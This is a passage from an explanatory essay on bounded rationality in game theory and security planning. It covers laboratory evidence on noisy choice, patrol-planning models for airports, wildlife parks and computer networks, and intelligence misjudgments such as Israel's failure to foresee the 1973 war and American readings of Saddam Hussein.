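| Quantal response equilibrium with the same additions | 86% |
| Mixture of levels, with the mixture and both kinds of noise varying by game | 97% |

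If anything, the score for Nash equilibrium overstates its accuracy, because it measures only how closely the predictions rise and fall with people's choices. Zhu and colleagues found that equilibrium had a higher average squared error than random guessing, at 0.16 against 0.09. This can happen because an equilibrium without randomising predicts that everyone will choose the same action. If 70% of people choose it, the prediction is off by 30 percentage points, while a forecast of 50% would be off by only 20. A forecaster who used equilibrium to pick the more likely action would often be right, but treating that action as certain would lead to large errors.

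Quantal response equilibrium and the level-2 model score the same, although quantal response equilibrium assumes that players anticipate each other correctly and the level-2 model assumes that they think only two steps ahead. These data are therefore strong evidence that people do not choose perfectly, but much weaker evidence about how well people predict each other.

The last row of the table shows that most of the remaining error disappears once the amount of noise can differ from game to game. People chose more erratically when the payoffs varied widely, when one player stood to gain much more than the other, and when finding the equilibrium took more steps. They were more consistent when one equilibrium was the best outcome for both players. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people also took longer and felt less sure of their answers in the games that Zhu and colleagues had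 rated as more complex, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

A value of λ that works in one game may therefore be wrong in the next. This is a problem for applying laboratory estimates to an adversary, especially because a crisis has many of the features that made choices noisier.

### Stakes, students and experience

The money in these experiments was trivial. Participants in the study by Zhu and colleagues could win a bonus of at most 50 cents, and a point in the ten earlier studies was worth between 1 and 10 cents. The quantal response formula implies that larger stakes reduce mistakes. If λ stays at 0.2, multiplying the payoffs by ten would turn a 5-cent advantage, which people take 73% of the time, into a 50-cent advantage, which they would almost always take.

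Newspapers have run the guessing game with much larger prizes. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. About 7,900 readers entered and had one or two weeks to think. The prize was two business-class return tickets to New York or Chicago in the first contest, about $800 in the second and about $600 in the third. The average guesses, in the same order, were 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08, which were lower than in Nagel's laboratory but still far from 0. The most popular guesses included 33 and 22.

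These contests are weaker evidence about the effect of stakes than their prizes suggest. In *Expansión*, 3,696 entrants competed for $800, so the average entrant could expect about 22 cents, less than the roughly 80 cents that each of Nagel's laboratory subjects could expect in a round. Professional sport is a better test because the people making the choices have a great deal to gain from choosing well. Kovash and Levitt found that baseball pitchers and football coaches still departed from equilibrium.

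The contests are much better evidence against the objection that only students behave this way. Zhu and colleagues also recruited adults aged 18 to 86, though all were in the United States. Expertise makes some difference. Nagel and colleagues found that the equilibrium guess was a common choice only among newspaper readers and game theorists. It still lost in the newspaper contests, where the winning numbers were between 13 and 17. Readers who worked out the equilibrium were wrong if they assumed that everyone else had done the same.

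The most serious objection is that people gain experience, so equilibrium may describe where they end up even if it does not describe where they start. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one, and their guesses fell towards 0. Yet the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps throughout. People took the last average as their new starting point, so after a first-round average of 36.7, a player who thinks two steps ahead guesses 16.3. Play can therefore approach an equilibrium without anyone reasoning more deeply, provided people play the same game repeatedly.

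In the asymmetric version of matching pennies, practice removes much of the error but usually not all of it. Ann's behaviour differed from equilibrium by about 45 percentage points when people played once, and by about 10 to 15 points in several American experiments with repeated play.

*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) describes an experiment at Tsinghua University in which play came closer still to equilibrium. Over 50 rounds of the 320-cent game, players in Ann's position were on average within three percentage points of 50:50. The paper suggests that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's perspective. But the result is hard to attribute to good strategic reasoning. In one session, players in Bob's position chose right 71% of the time, well below the equilibrium 87.5%. At that rate, top was worth 121 on average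 and bottom only 68, so players in Ann's position gave up a lot by choosing bottom half the time.

The Bobs in that session did learn. They began by playing right about 66% of the time and moved towards equilibrium by a quarter of a percentage point per round. At that pace, they would have needed about 86 rounds to reach it.

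## Attacker models fitted to data, and plans that do without them

If people choose noisily in laboratory games, attackers probably do too, and a patrol plan built for a perfectly rational attacker may protect the wrong places. Some researchers therefore fit a model of the attacker's choices to data and plan against that model. Others look for plans that work tolerably well whatever the attacker does.

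### A noisy attacker in the two-target game

In the game with one guard and two targets, the equilibrium plan keeps the guard at A two thirds of the time. If the defender guards A only 60% of the time, an attack on A is worth 1.2 to the attacker and one on B is worth 0.4, so a perfectly rational attacker always strikes A. An attacker who follows the logit rule, the usual form of quantal response, strikes A with probability 0.69 if λ is 1 and 0.98 if λ is 5.

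Planning for this attacker hardly helps in the zero-sum game. If λ is 1, the defender's best plan is to guard A about 70% of the time, which reduces her average loss from 0.67 to 0.64.

Knowing λ helps the defender much more in the version where B is full of people and she loses 12 if it is attacked unguarded. Her plan for a perfect attacker is to guard A just under two thirds of the time, say 66%, and she loses an average of 0.72 if he attacks A as expected. But A is better for him by only 0.08, and a noisy attacker barely responds to such a small difference. If λ is 5, he attacks B 40% of the time and her average loss is 3.34. If she had known λ, she could have guarded A 60% of the time and reduced that loss to 1.29.

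In 2011, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues computed defensive plans against attackers who follow either quantal response or prospect theory (*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*). Prospect theory is a psychological model in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities. Against human players, these plans did better than those from the leading earlier method.

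### Limiting the damage without a model

These plans need a good estimate of λ, and a defender may not have the data to make one. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method, MATCH, that doesn't need this estimate. The defender still plans for the attacker's best response, but also limits how much his mistakes can hurt her. If he picks a target that is worse for him, her extra loss must be at most β times the amount he loses by the mistake. With β set to 1, a mistake that lowers his payoff by 2 can lower hers by at most 2.

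Under MATCH, the defender guards A 47% of the time in the game with the crowded target. The table compares the defender's average loss under MATCH and four other plans.

| Time the guard spends at A | Plan designed for | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss if λ = 5 | Loss if λ = 1 | Largest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | Perfect attacker | 0.72 | 3.34 | 3.85 | 7.24 |
| 60% | λ = 5 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 2.81 | 6.40 |
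| 52% | λ = 1 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 2.34 | 5.28 |
| 47% | MATCH, β = 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.44 | 4.58 |
| 36% | Worst case | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 |

MATCH is not the best plan against any of these attackers, but its loss varies little between them. The worst-case plan's loss varies even less, but that plan ignores everything the defender knows about what the attacker wants. MATCH still makes some assumptions about the attacker's mistakes. Setting β to 2 produces the 52% plan, which is the best one if λ is 1, so choosing β is partly a guess about how noisy his choices are.

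### Weighing guards, rewards and penalties separately

In early experiments, MATCH beat the quantal response plans even when researchers had estimated λ carefully and had not tuned β at all. This raised the question of whether modelling the attacker was worth the trouble. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, argued that it was, provided the model dropped expected payoffs as well as perfect choice. Their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), gives each target a score:

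score = *w*₁ × coverage probability + *w*₂ × reward + *w*₃ × penalty.

The attacker then chooses by the logit rule, with scores in place of expected payoffs. From the choices of 33 people, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights at −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Raising coverage by ten percentage points therefore deters an attacker as much as cutting the reward by about 2.7 points. In an expected payoff, the effect of extra coverage depends on how much the attacker could gain or lose at that target, but in SUQR it is the same at every target. This is hard to justify as a way of maximising anything, but people may well use a similar rule of thumb.

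The forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. Under the equilibrium plan in the zero-sum two-target game, Nash equilibrium predicts that the attacker strikes A a third of the time, while the ordinary logit rule predicts half the time. SUQR with these weights predicts 14%, because A has twice as much coverage as B. The weights come from a larger game, so the 14% figure is only an illustration. SUQR's predictions passed a statistical test of fit on 51% of 100 new sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

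The researchers tested the plans in an online game with three guards and eight targets, like the terminals at Los Angeles airport. Players saw every payoff and coverage probability and picked one target to attack. The table shows how often each plan did significantly better for the defender across 22 sets of payoffs.

| Players and game | Rival plan | SUQR plan better | No significant difference | Rival better |
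|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | Perfectly rational attacker | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts, current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, were only slightly more rational than the online workers. The estimates of λ were 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers, which means that the experts would pick the better of two targets one point apart 71% of the time, and the workers 68%. This is good evidence that amateurs aren't the only people who make such mistakes, but weaker evidence about terrorists, who have far more at stake and longer to think.

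SUQR's advantage over MATCH is smaller than it looks in the table. The researchers chose payoffs for which the methods recommended different plans, so the table overstates how often the choice of method matters. When they gave MATCH the SUQR scores and tuned β, the SUQR plan's lead among online workers shrank to five wins against three. Much of SUQR's original advantage therefore came from a better account of what attracts attackers, which a robust plan can use too.

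### Attackers who come back

Poachers and smugglers attack repeatedly, so a defender can refit her model as she learns more. Kar, Fang and colleagues tested how well this works in *A Game of Thrones* (2015). Online players acted as poachers, each placing a snare in one of 25 squares of a park, nine of which had a ranger at any time. A coloured map showed how likely each square was to have a ranger. Each group played five rounds over a few weeks, and about 38 people per group finished. In the first round, every group faced the maximin plan, which makes the defender's worst average outcome as good as possible. After that, the researchers fitted a model to each group's choices and used it to draw up the next plan.

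The first attempt at fitting SUQR gave coverage a positive weight, as if rangers attracted poachers. A defender who believed this would post her rangers in fixed squares and leave the others permanently open. The researchers corrected this by allowing for distorted perceptions of probability. Players acted as if low and moderate chances of meeting a ranger were smaller than they were and high chances were larger, which is the opposite of what prospect theory predicts.

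Even with this correction, refitting made the defender's results worse at first. In the second round, all the established models did significantly worse than the maximin plan. In one layout of the park, the defender averaged −5.26 with corrected SUQR and −0.18 with maximin. Only one of these models made up its early losses within five rounds, and only in one layout. Kar and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind would not have solved this. The first-round data cover responses to one plan, with a narrow range of coverage levels, but the model has to predict responses to a very different plan.

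Their own model, SHARP, also treats a target as more attractive if past attacks on similar targets succeeded, and less attractive if they failed. On average, 75% of players who had succeeded chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. SHARP applies a quarter of this adjustment after the first of five rounds and all of it after the fourth. It did better than the other models in every round. In the layout where SUQR did so badly, SHARP's second-round average was −0.10, only slightly better than maximin's, so its main benefit there was avoiding a result as bad as SUQR's.

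*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a 40-round cyber-defence game in which human defenders also tended to repeat a choice that had worked and avoid one that had failed, while automated defenders did not.

### Predicting real poachers

Wildlife rangers face this problem in practice, and they have years of records. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where poachers will strike and uses the predictions to plan patrols. Its early versions used behavioural models like SUQR, which suited the records poorly. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues compared 41 models on data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda for 2003 to 2015. Decision trees, which classify places using a series of simple questions about features such as terrain and animal density, predicted attacks better than CAPTURE, the most elaborate of the behavioural models. CAPTURE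 sometimes predicted almost certain attacks across 80% of the park.

Rangers then spent a month patrolling areas that the new model recommended and found ten times as many signs of illegal activity as the historical average, including a poached elephant and a roll of elephant snares. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) calls this trial inconclusive because it had no control group. The number of rangers and the amount of poaching both change over time, so a comparison with past years can mislead.

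In *Taking it for a Test Drive*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues ran a better test in the same park. Over five months, rangers walked about 452 kilometres across 27 areas, some where the model predicted a lot of poaching and some where it predicted little. They found twelve times as much poaching per kilometre in the high-risk areas. Xu and colleagues point out that only 9% of the areas in this test were high-risk, and they extended the method to two other parks. They chose places that rangers had rarely visited and did not tell the rangers the model's predictions. The table shows the number of patrolled one-kilometre squares where rangers found signs of poaching.

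| Park | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Uganda, November 2017 to March 2018 | 23 of 54 | 12 of 55 | 3 of 23 |
| Srepok, Cambodia, December 2018 to January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |

The Cambodian result is the more convincing of the two. In Murchison Falls, the rangers walked about twice as far per square in high-risk areas as in low-risk ones, and people who search longer find more snares. Per kilometre, the rangers found slightly more snares in medium-risk squares than in high-risk ones. In Srepok, rangers covered similar distances in all three risk groups and still found many more snares in the high-risk squares.

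These trials are much better evidence about real attackers than anything from airports or ports, and they show that poachers are fairly predictable. But the predictions come from patterns in past data and do not depend on poachers playing an equilibrium. The trials tested only the forecasts, not whether patrols based on them reduce poaching.

A forecast may also stop working when conditions change. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) reports that rangers in China found 22 snares in a two-day trial in October 2017, but only 7 in 34 patrol shifts over the following winter. The rangers attributed the drop mainly to a government crackdown on poaching. They may be right, but the first trial was so short that luck could explain much of the difference.

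Methods that make even fewer assumptions about the attacker need more data. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, trained a neural network to predict how well a defender's plan would do, without giving it the attacker's payoffs or decision rule. The network did well against simulated attackers, but it learned from 5,000 past examples for each game, far more than most defenders will ever have.

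### Betting on a habit

A defender who exploits an attacker's habit loses if the attacker drops it. In the zero-sum two-target game, suppose the attacker has been striking A 70% of the time. The defender's best response is to guard A all the time, which turns the attacker's average gain of 0.67 into a loss of 0.8. But if the attacker switches to B, he gains 2 every time. The table shows the attacker's average gain under this plan, the equilibrium plan and a compromise.

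| Time the guard spends at A | Attacker strikes A 70% of the time | Attacker switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Always | −0.80 | 2.00 |

A plan's *exploitability* is how much more a perfectly informed opponent could gain against it than against the equilibrium plan. In this example, it is 1.33 for always guarding A, 0.53 for the compromise and zero for the equilibrium plan. Always guarding A saves the defender 1.47 per attack while the attacker keeps his habit, but loses her 1.33 per attack once he moves to B. She comes out ahead if he keeps the habit for more than about 48% of his attacks.

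Always guarding A is the defender's best response whenever the attacker strikes A more than a third of the time. If his true rate were one third, there would be only a 2% chance of seeing seven or more of ten attacks at A, so she has good evidence that it is higher. The main difficulty is that he made those ten attacks while she was still guarding B some of the time, and an attacker who watches the patrols will notice when she stops. SUQR had the same problem in the second round of the poaching experiment. Always guarding A is safer against poachers who take little notice of patrols than against a terrorist group that studies them for months.

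### Why ties make plans fragile

A defender can also be too optimistic without trying to exploit an attacker. In standard Stackelberg plans, the defender often shifts coverage between targets until several are equally attractive to the attacker. The plans then rely on the usual assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, examined how this assumption affects plans for placing decoys in a computer network. Their larger network has 16 machines, some of them copies of one another. In one version, the standard plan made three servers with the same flaw and two gateways exactly equally attractive to the attacker. The defender's payoff was −76.92 if the attacker picked a machine that suited her, but about −77.4 against a quantal attacker, who divides his attacks evenly among the five. In a version that scored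 the flaws differently, nine machines tied, and facing a quantal attacker lowered her payoff by about 17 points.

A small shift in coverage breaks a tie for a perfectly rational attacker, but a noisy attacker responds only to differences that are large relative to 1/λ. In the two-target game with the crowded target, a defender who wants the noisy attacker to strike A 95% of the time has to reduce her coverage of A to 62% if λ is 5, and to 42% if λ is 1.

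In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that such fragility is normal. For almost all payoffs, if the best plan to commit to involves randomising, the attacker has another best response that leaves the defender worse off. Zero-sum games are an exception, because two targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. This is another reason to trust the equilibrium plan more in a zero-sum game than in a realistic one where the two sides value targets differently.

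Rahman and colleagues address this by planning for a quantal attacker from the start. Their plan beat the standard one in all 144 combinations of game, assumed λ and true λ, so a defender can gain from it even if her estimate of λ is poor. The two plans protected mostly the same machines and differed mainly in how they divided the coverage. In the game with the five-way tie, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% from a separate test of 25 settings, which are hard to reconcile with those figures.

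All 144 comparisons used simulated attackers who followed the logit rule, the rule on which the quantal plan is based. In another test against 18 simulated attackers, several of whom followed other rules, the quantal plan won twelve times, effectively tied twice and lost narrowly four times. All four losses were to attackers who usually or always struck the single target that looked best to them.

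Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the margins are modest and that their game is played only once, so attackers cannot learn. Both networks use the same eight software flaws, and the values of λ come from experiments on physical security. The logit rule also treats identical machines as separate options, so in the five-way tie it assigns 60% of attacks to the three servers. A hacker who chose between servers and gateways before picking a machine might split the attacks equally between the two types.

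### Biases in human hackers

Experiments with hackers could provide estimates of λ to replace these borrowed values, and might also reveal weaknesses more specific than random error. According to *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), this research is still young because earlier studies concentrated on attackers' skills. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, has since funded the ReSCIND programme to find psychological weaknesses that defenders can use to slow attackers down.

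The GAMBiT project put skilled attackers into a realistic company network of about 40 machines. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments run between July 2024 and March 2025. Each had 19 or 20 participants, who spent two eight-hour days looking for targets and stealing data while the researchers recorded their keystrokes, network traffic and notes. In the first and third experiments, the network contained traps designed to trigger particular biases. One tested loss aversion by offering a choice between a slower, safer route and a file pointing to passwords that gave faster access with a higher risk of detection. Other traps included useless folders with memorable names, ordinary accounts whose names suggested administrator privileges, and dead ends that encouraged people to keep going. The second experiment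 had no traps and served as a control.

This setting is much more realistic than choosing among eight boxes on a screen, but the groups are small. A comparison between two groups of 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology. The experiments also took place months apart and differed in more than the traps, so some differences in their results may have other causes.

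Other studies look for individual biases. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) randomly assigned participants to a task on loss aversion or one on "satisfaction of search", the tendency to stop looking after finding one thing. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025), which ReSCIND helped fund, examines reluctance to take risks with unknown odds.

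To use a bias against an intruder, a defender has to recognise it during the attack. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) proposes a way to detect the sunk cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because of the effort already spent on it. Whenever an attacker repeats an action whose expected future value is negative, the defender raises her estimate of how prone he is to the fallacy. But she calculates that value from her own assumptions about what he wants and how much he fears discovery. If a hacker spends hours on a server that she considers worthless, he may be showing the fallacy, or he may want something on it that she has not thought of.

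## What the adversary wants and believes

Governments can misjudge what an adversary wants as easily as network defenders can. An analyst forecasting a war has to guess what a foreign leader values, what the leader expects to happen, and whether a single leader is making the decision.

### How governments misread each other

People tend to fit new information into what they already believe. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, put this first in a list of fourteen ways states misjudge one another. In an experiment he cites, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colours, such as a red spade, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Evidence about another government's intentions is far more ambiguous than a playing card, and that government may be trying to deceive.

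Jervis did not think this tendency was irrational in itself, because nobody could learn much if they dropped a well-supported theory whenever a fact didn't fit. Suppose an army is four times as likely to mass at the border if it is about to attack as if it is not. Before the army moved, one analyst put the chance of war at 2% and another put it at 20%. By Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising probabilities, the first should now say 7.5% and the second 50%. If calling up the reserves does a tenth as much harm as facing an attack without them, it makes sense only when the chance of war is above 10%, so the analysts will give opposite advice on the same evidence even though neither has reasoned badly.

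Explaining away each warning separately is a mistake, however. Suppose five independent warnings arrive, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. Together they should raise the first analyst's estimate from 2% to about 40%. If he dismisses the 4% estimate after each warning and returns to 2%, he will never raise the alarm. Jervis similarly suggests that people fit contradictory information into an old belief more easily when it arrives gradually.

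People who turn out to be right about an adversary aren't reliably more open-minded than those who turn out to be wrong. Jervis argues that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each German action to his own beliefs just as Chamberlain did. People also forget that evidence for their theory may fit another one equally well. In 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships heading towards Norway and expected them to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' early course was consistent with both a breakout and an invasion of Norway.

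Governments tend to see an adversary as more united than it is. They know about the quarrels and blunders in their own offices, but see only the results of the other side's. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa provoked each other while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Each government assumed its own agents were following instructions and the other side's conduct was official policy. This habit can make the rational actor model look better than it is, since an analyst can usually think of a plan that would explain what happened.

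Leaders who are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that others can see their intentions clearly. Jervis gives an example from the Korean War in *Deterrence and Perception*. In 1950, American leaders did not intend to threaten China and thought this was clear to everyone, so they did not grasp that China feared an American conquest of North Korea.

This assumption can turn defensive measures into a spiral of hostility. In the game of arms and restraint described earlier, a state does better to show restraint only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose two peaceful states are each 75% sure that the other is peaceful. One buys weapons for its own defence. Peaceful states buy weapons half the time, and aggressive states always do. The neighbour, reasoning correctly, is now only 60% sure that the first state is peaceful, so it arms too. The first state mistakenly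 thinks its own peacefulness is obvious, so it sees no innocent reason for the neighbour to arm and wrongly concludes that the neighbour is aggressive.

Firmness is a good policy against an aggressor looking for weakness but a bad one against a frightened neighbour. Jervis thought that those who recommended deterring the Soviet Union and those who warned of a spiral disagreed mainly about what Soviet leaders wanted, a question that a general theory of conflict could not settle.

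Governments also misjudge what others would count as a punishment. Theodore Roosevelt once threatened to send troops into a Cuban civil conflict if anyone raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. In the 1960s, the United States worked hard to make its threats against North Vietnam credible, but the North preferred fighting the threatened war to giving up reunification.

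Misperception can also deter a government that no one is trying to deter. In the 1930s, British planners overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25 and wrongly believed that Germany had built its air force to destroy cities. Jervis notes that the Royal Air Force, which supplied much of the intelligence, owed its existence as a separate service to the belief that such bombing worked.

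### Why Israel did not expect war in October 1973

In June 1967, Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days, and took the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Egypt and Syria attacked on both fronts on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The day before, Israeli Military Intelligence still rated the probability of war as low. It gave a definite warning at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, but even then it expected the war to begin four hours later than it did.

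The Agranat Commission (1974), the Israeli government's inquiry into the failure to foresee the 1973 war, blamed an assumption that intelligence officers called "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could attack deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. These beliefs had good military grounds. According to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, Israeli pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground in 1967, and by 1973 they flew almost three times as many training hours as Egyptian pilots. Senior Israeli officers thought Egypt still needed a couple of years before it could strike deep inside Israel.

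The conception was a rational actor forecast. If Egypt wanted to reconquer the Sinai and could not do so without air power, it would wait. American analysts reasoned similarly. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) quotes an assessment, published on the day the war began, that an Egyptian attack "makes little sense" and a Syrian one would be suicidal.

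Egypt's war minister, General Muhammad Sadiq, agreed with much of this. Gawrych reports that Egyptian army studies predicted 17,000 casualties in crossing the Suez Canal, and Soviet estimates were as high as 35,000 over four days. Sadiq wanted to wait until Egypt had an army that could win. President Anwar Sadat thought Egypt could not wait another five to ten years, and he dismissed Sadiq in October 1972.

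Sadat wanted a war that would restart diplomacy. According to Kipnis (2023), he opened a secret channel to Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, in February 1973 while preparing a limited war in case his peace initiative failed. In *Directive from President Sadat to the Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces* (1973), he told his generals to inflict heavy losses on Israel and convince it that keeping the land would do it more harm than good. He did not ask them to destroy the Israeli army or retake all of the Sinai. They planned to seize a strip about ten kilometres deep and protect the crossing with anti-aircraft missiles. The conception had left out this kind of limited attack, which did not require an air force that could compete with Israel's.

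A made-up example shows how the forecast depends on Sadat's payoffs. Suppose the military outcome of a war is worth −10 to Sadat, but the war has a 40% chance of starting negotiations worth 20 to him, and continued deadlock is worth −4.

| What the analyst counts | Value of war to Sadat | Value of waiting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military results only | −10 | 0 | Peace |
| Military results and diplomacy | −2 | 0 | Peace |
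| Military results, diplomacy and the cost of deadlock | −2 | −4 | War |

In the last row, Sadat expects war to leave him worse off than he is now, but he expects waiting to be even worse. Israel's threat to fight back was entirely credible, but it was not *capable* in Zagare and Kilgour's terms, because Sadat preferred war to the status quo.

Some American analysts considered Sadat's political aims. A CIA-issued national estimate of May 1973 said that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences". A State Department memorandum from the same month, published by the National Security Archive, put the chance of war by autumn at better than even because Sadat wanted to draw the great powers into diplomacy. This was also a rational actor forecast, with different payoffs. The CIA's history lists "the 'rational actor' fallacy" among the causes of the failure. One success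 does not prove that the method is reliable, but it suggests that this name is slightly misleading, because the mistake was to assume that Sadat shared the analysts' idea of what was worth fighting for.

Understanding Sadat's aims would still have left the timing of an attack uncertain. He had threatened war repeatedly over the previous two years without starting one, and Egyptian troops had held similar exercises before. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that two days before the attack, at least 93% of Egypt's officers still did not know it was coming. But other evidence was stronger. *NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023) reports that the US National Security Agency had concluded by September that Egypt would attack in early October.

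An Egyptian source met the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, on the night before the war. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* contains a translation of the report of their meeting. The source put the chance of an attack the next day at 99%. When asked about the logic of starting a war now, he said it made no sense, but he also said Egypt had no hope of achieving anything through political contacts. The Egyptians could not understand why Israel had not responded to their preparations. They thought the Israelis either were confident of destroying the attackers or had not understood what was happening. The source thought Israel knew everything and was pretending not to. He suggested that news reports proving Israel knew the plan might still stop the war.

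Fifty years later, Israel made a similar mistake about Hamas. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that an army inquiry found senior officers had underestimated both the group's capabilities and its intentions. They had seen its leader, Yahya Sinwar, as a pragmatist and believed that Israel had deterred Hamas, according to FDD's *'IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians'* (2025). The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that three of the inquiry's findings match those of the Agranat Commission. But such inquiries begin with a known disaster, which makes it much easier to pick out the warnings that mattered.

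### Saddam Hussein in 1990–91 and 2003

American forces captured a large collection of Iraqi state records in 2003, including recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. The records give an unusually direct view of an adversary's reasoning.

When Iraqi troops gathered on the border with Kuwait in July 1990, many American and Arab officials expected a bluff or at most a limited land grab. Iraq was exhausted and deep in debt after eight years of war with Iran, but Saddam saw the debt as a reason to act. He accused Kuwait of ruining Iraq by pumping too much oil and driving down the price. The recordings show that he had believed in American plots against him since at least 1986, when he learned that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Officials who expected restraint therefore overestimated how tolerable he found the status quo.

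After Saddam invaded Kuwait, the United States and its allies assembled a far stronger force and gave him until 15 January 1991 to leave. A leader who foresaw a quick defeat and cared mainly about his army would have withdrawn. Saddam expected a bloody ground war that the American public would not tolerate. He had told the American ambassador the previous July that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He also counted his own survival as a victory, and retreating under threat might have endangered it. The coalition's threat was probably credible by January, but Saddam expected a less severe defeat than he suffered, and his opponents underestimated how much withdrawing would harm him.

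In 2003, American analysts misjudged Iraq's weapons through the same kind of reasoning. Iraq had destroyed its remaining stocks of chemical and biological weapons in 1991, yet it obstructed inspectors for years. Many analysts reasoned that a leader with nothing to hide would prove it rather than risk an invasion, so they concluded that Saddam was hiding something.

They gave too little weight to his other enemies. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to admit inspectors. Captured officials told American military researchers that he also feared a coup or an uprising more than an invasion, and expected France and Russia to restrain Washington. Suppose revealing his weakness would do him 3 units of harm and an invasion would do him 20, and full openness would prevent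 the invasion. He should then open up only if he thinks the chance of an invasion would otherwise be above 15%. A leader who puts it at 10% will not open up fully, even if the true chance is 90%.

This explanation relies partly on what prisoners said after Iraq's defeat, and historians dispute it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2020 that Iraq was not following a deliberate policy of ambiguity. In her account, its leaders feared that fully confessing to past cheating would bring more punishment, and they could not fully control the subordinates who dealt with inspectors. If she is right, the analysts' main error was to treat the Iraqi state as one person who could simply decide to disclose everything.

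### Judging deterrence by its failures

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein thought that cases like Egypt's counted against deterrence theory itself. In *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989), they listed four assumptions the theory generally makes about a would-be attacker: that he is instrumentally rational, that he takes risks for gain, that domestic politics does not constrain him, and that he can tell whether he is the challenger or the defender. Their case studies contradicted these assumptions. They wrote that such theories are about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments".

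Lebow and Stein found that leaders were more often trying to escape a worsening position than to seize an opportunity. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that the United States was stronger, but an American oil embargo meant to restrain Japan helped persuade them to attack by convincing them that waiting would leave them weaker still. Lebow and Stein also argued that leaders who feel they have to act tend to convince themselves that the plan will work and to dismiss warnings. In 1969, Egypt began a war of attrition along the Suez Canal, wrongly expecting that Israel would accept heavy casualties without escalating.

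In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) replied that these studies were impressive as history but did not show that the theory fails. One problem is that most of the cases were failures of deterrence, and failures alone can't show whether a factor makes failure more likely. Suppose deterrence works in 90 of 100 disputes, and historians find that the challenger felt desperate in eight of the ten failures. If challengers also felt desperate in nine of the 90 successes, the failure rate is 47% when the challenger is desperate and 2% otherwise. If they felt desperate in 72 of the successes, the failure rate is 10% either way.

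Lebow acknowledged that conclusions from failures alone are tentative. He and Stein had a good reason to choose failures, since a success may leave nothing to study except a government that did not act, but the limitation remains. Stein's work on Egypt partly addresses it, because it covers five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egyptian leaders seriously considered force, and not all of them led to war. She found that the leaders concentrated on their own needs and gave little thought to Israel's interests on all five occasions. That is evidence against the usual account of how challengers calculate, but because this focus was common to all five, it cannot explain why Egypt attacked on some occasions and not on others.

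The case studies are strong evidence that deterrence can fail against a leader who believes the threat. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, which a forecaster also needs to know.

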